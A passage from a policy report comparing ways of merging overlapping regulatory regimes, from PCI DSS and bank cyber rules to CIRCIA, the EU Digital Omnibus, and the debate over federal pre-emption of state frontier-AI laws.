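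Another framework might fill a gap in embedded evaluation. Anthropic noted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers could at least compare the restrictions they work under. The standard would be more useful if companies had to accept minimum terms before calling an evaluation independent.

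None of the four assignments at OpenAI is about the security of model weights, and Anthropic's description of Accenture's work doesn't mention it. These arrangements may therefore do little to verify the White House commitment on weight security, the commitment for which companies had published the least evidence.

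## Attempts to merge overlapping regimes

When a government or industry merges two sets of rules, researchers can learn how useful the overlap was if someone measures security before and after. Researchers have not studied most mergers this way, but American bank supervision is an exception. After Congress encouraged agencies to replace two examinations with one, banks' costs fell and supervision became more lenient.

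### Five card programmes into one

In the early 2000s, each major card brand ran its own security programme for merchants. A shop that accepted Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB might have had to give five companies evidence about the same payment system.

The card brands published the first version of PCI DSS in December 2004. They based it largely on the 12 requirements in Visa's programme and took the remote scans mostly from Mastercard's. In 2006 the five brands founded a council to maintain the standard.

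The merger left merchants with one set of technical requirements, and all five card brands accept an assessment against it. But the brands didn't merge enforcement. Each still sets its own penalties and decides how much proof of compliance to require. Visa and Mastercard have generally put merchants in their top tier when they handle more than six million transactions a year on that brand's cards, while American Express has used a threshold of 2.5 million. The same shop can therefore need a full audit for one brand and only a questionnaire for another.

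The merger almost certainly saved merchants work, but its effect on security is unknown. The standard applied to merchants in general, so there was no obvious comparison group, and online shopping was growing quickly, which gave thieves more to steal. The figures on full compliance come from later years, and there are no equivalent figures from before 2004.

The standard used to apply only to the part of a network that held card data, which shows a drawback that mergers can have. If the card brands had kept their five separate programmes, one might have covered the whole network, though all five could easily have had the same gap. Under the single standard, every merchant had the same gap until the council fixed it, but one correction was then enough for all of them.

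### One list for the banks

The card brands could merge their rules because they owned them. Banks can't merge their regulators' rules, so a group of banks and trade associations combined the requirements into a list of their own. They collected more than 2,300 provisions from regulations and supervisory guidance, sorted them under the headings of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and added sections on governance and dependence on suppliers, which regulators stressed more than NIST did in its framework. They then wrote one statement for each group of similar provisions.

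The first version of the merged list, called the Profile and now maintained by the nonprofit Cyber Risk Institute, was published in 2018 and had 277 statements. Firms answer a short questionnaire to determine how much damage their failure could do to the financial system, and the least important firms answer only about half the statements. Version 2.0, published in 2024, has 318 statements, 15% more than in 2018.

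Reducing 2,300 provisions to 277 statements mostly saves work in reading, matching and answering questions. It doesn't cut total work by 88%, because many of the provisions required the same thing in different words, and a careful bank would have done that work only once.

Supervisors accepted the Profile only in part. The federal bank supervisors' coordinating council listed it among several tools banks could use but endorsed none of them, and retired its own assessment tool in August 2025. A bank can show an examiner its Profile answers, but the examiner can still ask for more. All of the original provisions remain in force, so the Profile serves as a common set of controls for the industry.

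No published study seems to compare breaches at banks before and after they adopted the Profile. Such a comparison would have selection bias, since banks choose whether to use the Profile. A fairer measure would be how many hours the same bank spends on examinations before and after adoption, and how many faults its examiners find.

### The American effort to harmonise cyber rules

The US government has also tried to reduce overlap among regulators' cyber rules. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director is responsible for coordinating this work. In August 2023 the office asked the public where the rules overlapped and how one regulator might accept another's finding that a company met basic requirements. It received more than 100 comments. The next year the White House added pilot programmes for this kind of acceptance and planned to finish them by March 2025, according to Hinchman's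 *Cybersecurity* (2024), GAO testimony to a Senate committee.

GAO also wanted the office to measure whether its wider cybersecurity strategy worked. The office's staff replied that this wasn't yet realistic because the field in general had no outcome measures. GAO disagreed, and Hinchman pointed out that the Treasury already collected figures on ransomware, with reported incidents totalling about $886 million in 2021. GAO is right that some measures exist, but ransomware losses would be a poor test of harmonisation because they depend on how active criminals are and how many victims report them. The effect of a merged rulebook could also easily be too small to notice.

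GAO found that by July 2026 many of the federal efforts had been delayed and had made limited progress. The administration had paused harmonisation work under an April 2024 presidential memorandum pending a review of the memorandum, which was still under way in June 2026. A forum for regulators to coordinate had been inactive since late 2024. The Department of Homeland Security had recommended common definitions, deadlines and triggers for incident reports in September 2023, but had not said what happened to those recommendations. A new national strategy in March 2026 included a commitment to streamline cyber rules, but it still had no implementation plan four months later. The National Cyber Director's office did not answer GAO's questions.

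The office's limited authority probably explains this better than a lack of political support, since Cybersecurity Dive noted that both the Biden and Trump administrations had promised to rationalise the rules. The office can coordinate regulators but can't rewrite their rules, many of which implement separate laws. The card brands needed only five companies to agree, whereas GAO counted rules from 37 agencies.

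### A rule that could merge reports or add one

The nearest thing to a federal merger is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a reporting rule for organisations that run services such as power and water. They would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

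CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The final text wasn't public. The law firm Wiley listed alignment with other reporting regimes among the issues that companies might still want to raise with officials, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

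Whether the rule merges reports depends mostly on an exception for companies that already have to send another agency a substantially similar report. A single report might then satisfy both requirements. GAO says CISA intended to explore this with the financial sector.

Financial firms complained to GAO about three reporting deadlines, set by the credit union regulator, CISA and the SEC. One report could probably meet the first two. The SEC's deadline is for telling investors, who need different facts, so a confidential report to CISA couldn't replace that disclosure.

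Outside finance, the rule might fill gaps. GAO found sector-specific cyber regulations in only nine of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The one regulation it found in food and agriculture did not require any reporting. The rule could therefore duplicate existing requirements for a large bank but introduce the first mandatory incident report for a food company. An average over all sectors would hide this difference, and scrapping the rule because banks find it repetitive would ignore it.

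Other agencies have acted without waiting for the merger. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, Starks (2026) reported in October that a separate rule was nearly finished. The rule will give contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving certain sensitive government information. On 9 November, CISA also released a more detailed incident form, mostly for voluntary reports, but did not say whether companies would use it under CIRCIA.

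Federal News Network reported assurances from National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but nobody outside government can check them until the text is public. Even then, the exception will depend on agreements between agencies.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own simplification, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. One part covered data and cybersecurity, and another covered the AI Act.

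The first part would create a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies would submit reports there, and the system would pass them to the authorities responsible under five laws, including the GDPR and DORA, the financial sector's digital resilience rules.

Suppose an online bank suffers a major attack and loses customer records. DORA requires a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank learns of it. The GDPR gives the bank 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. With a single entry point, the bank would enter its name and the basic facts once, on one website. The bank would still have to decide whether each law applied, and each authority would still receive a report.

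The Commission also proposed to change the GDPR's notification duty. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the authority of a breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to pose a high risk to people. This would save more work than a shared website, but authorities would receive less information. An authority that receives reports of many small breaches at different companies might notice that they all use the same faulty software. Under the new threshold, it might not receive any of those reports.

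The five laws did not include the AI Act, so an AI provider could still have to report a serious incident separately. Lawmakers were also still negotiating the part of the package with the single entry point when they finished the AI part in 2026.

EU lawmakers moved faster on AI because the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and most of the supporting standards weren't ready. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the adopted law sets fixed dates. It delays the rules by 16 months for listed uses such as credit scoring and by a year for AI in regulated products.

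This postponement reduces duplicate work without merging any regimes, because companies no longer have to prepare evidence once by guesswork and again when the standards arrive. It also leaves people who apply for loans without these protections for another 16 months, though they keep their rights under other laws. The only part of the Omnibus known to be law by then delayed requirements, and the part that would combine reports was still a proposal.

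### Should federal law override state AI laws?

In the United States, the argument over merging AI rules is mainly about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters say a patchwork of state laws is expensive for companies and does little to protect people. Opponents reply that state laws serve as a backup while there is no federal law, and that states can try out rules.

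The proposals have become narrower over time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CSIS reports that a presidential order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly legislating anyway.

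On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains that states could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and that general laws would have stayed in force.

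People disagreed about whether the draft's pre-emption of state laws was modest, since it was much narrower than the moratorium but targeted laws on frontier safety. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

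The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. A press release reposted by Capitol Releases says the new version pre-empts less state law and that the advocacy group Public Knowledge now endorses it after opposing the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

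LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the Democrats at least 256 House seats and 55 in the Senate in the new Congress, and expects a sharp rise in both state and federal AI legislation. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill has to survive a possible veto by a president who prefers light regulation. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes. For now, no federal law overrides the state laws on frontier AI.

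### What the two sides assume

The patchwork of state laws probably doesn't burden frontier developers much yet, because the states have already done some harmonising themselves. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are so alike that one framework and one promptly filed incident report would usually satisfy all three. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, FRONTIER Act co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty states, but only a few states have passed such laws.

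Costs could rise if more states passed laws with different requirements. State officials who had to follow similar security rules from four federal agencies reported large increases in staff time. Some financial firms (Hinchman mentions four) told GAO that differing state laws on data breaches were harder to follow than one national rule would be. But businesses that use AI for hiring or lending mostly face state laws on deployment, which the June draft would not have changed. The companies facing the most varied state laws would therefore have gained the least from the draft.

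The evidence is mixed on whether a single federal rule would protect people better than the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act would cover a theft of model weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and none of the state laws do, so the federal rule would be better on this point. But Illinois requires an outside audit that the other two states don't.

State laws are backups to some extent, but not independent ones, because b in the reliability formula is high for laws that share a template. They are a much better backup against federal inaction. CSIS reports that the federal order of June 2026 on access to models before release is only voluntary. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, it would have removed state rules without putting binding ones in their place. PCI DSS, by contrast, replaced the card brands' old requirements with new ones.

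CSIS argues that states are test beds for AI regulation, and that the stricter experiments failed while modest ones that resemble industry practice became law. For example, California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. These outcomes show what legislators will pass, but not whether a shutdown requirement would have made models safer, since no developer ever had to follow it.

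The tests that could show whether the laws work have barely started, and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. If Congress barred state laws on AI development for three years from early 2027, and the audit requirement counted as such a law, the ban would stop the audits before the first report. The ban also wouldn't provide a useful comparison, because no state would still have rules in force to compare against.

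The bank studies suggest that any federal replacement should also be judged by whether it keeps the stricter check. A federal law that kept the strictest useful provision from each state would meet that standard. A law that kept only the provisions all the states share would lose the Illinois audit unless it included its own, as the FRONTIER Act does. Enforcement matters too, since a state attorney general may pursue a case that a federal official would rather leave alone.

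### Four ways to reduce overlap

Pre-emption is the most drastic way to deal with overlapping rules. The cases above involve four different remedies, though people often call all of them "harmonisation".

| Remedy | Duplication it removes | Backup it might lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Deciding several times whether the same event counts | A rule with a different trigger that catches what the others miss | The 2023 federal proposal for common incident definitions |
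| One report to many agencies | Entering and sending the same facts repeatedly | A second account of the event to compare with the first | The EU's single entry point; CIRCIA's exception |
| Mutual recognition | Repeating an audit or examination | A second examiner's independent look | State and federal bank examinations after 1994 |
| One rulebook | Reading, matching and meeting several sets of requirements | Another text that covers a risk the first omits | PCI DSS; a federal law that overrides state laws |

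Agreeing on shared definitions takes the least effort and makes the other remedies easier, because agencies can hardly share a report if they disagree about what an incident is. The risk depends on which definition they choose. If the EU Code had used the American states' definition, then, like those states' laws, it would not have covered a theft of model weights that hurt nobody. If regulators adopt the broadest trigger, they lose little protection in the cases they know about, but they may still lose some in cases nobody has thought of yet.

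A single report keeps the agencies separate, so each can still investigate and reach its own conclusion. It mostly saves clerical work, and may save less than companies hope because their staff still have to work out which events to report. It can also hide useful differences, such as the one between two sets of power-grid reports that federal officials had when they wrote a later order. An outage in a shared system could delay every agency's warning, and a single database of unrepaired weaknesses would be attractive to attackers.

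Mutual recognition, in which regulators accept each other's audits, removes much more of the expensive work. But it depends on trusting the other examiner, and bank supervisors who used the same rules still differed in strictness. Regulators could keep some of the protection of a second check by repeating a random sample of each other's examinations. If two AI regulators each repeated one in ten of the other's audits, they would avoid 90% of the second audits and still learn, over time, whether the other was missing problems. With only about a dozen frontier developers, that would mean roughly one repeated audit a year, so it could take many years to detect anything but a large difference.

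A single rulebook saves the most reading, but it also carries the largest risk that everyone will miss the same thing. The damage depends on how quickly someone can correct the omission. The PCI council can publish a new version for everyone, while Congress might take years to amend a law, and pre-emption could stop a state from acting in the meantime. A federal law could instead set a minimum and let states require more. Developers would then face differences between states only where a state had decided that the federal rules left something out.
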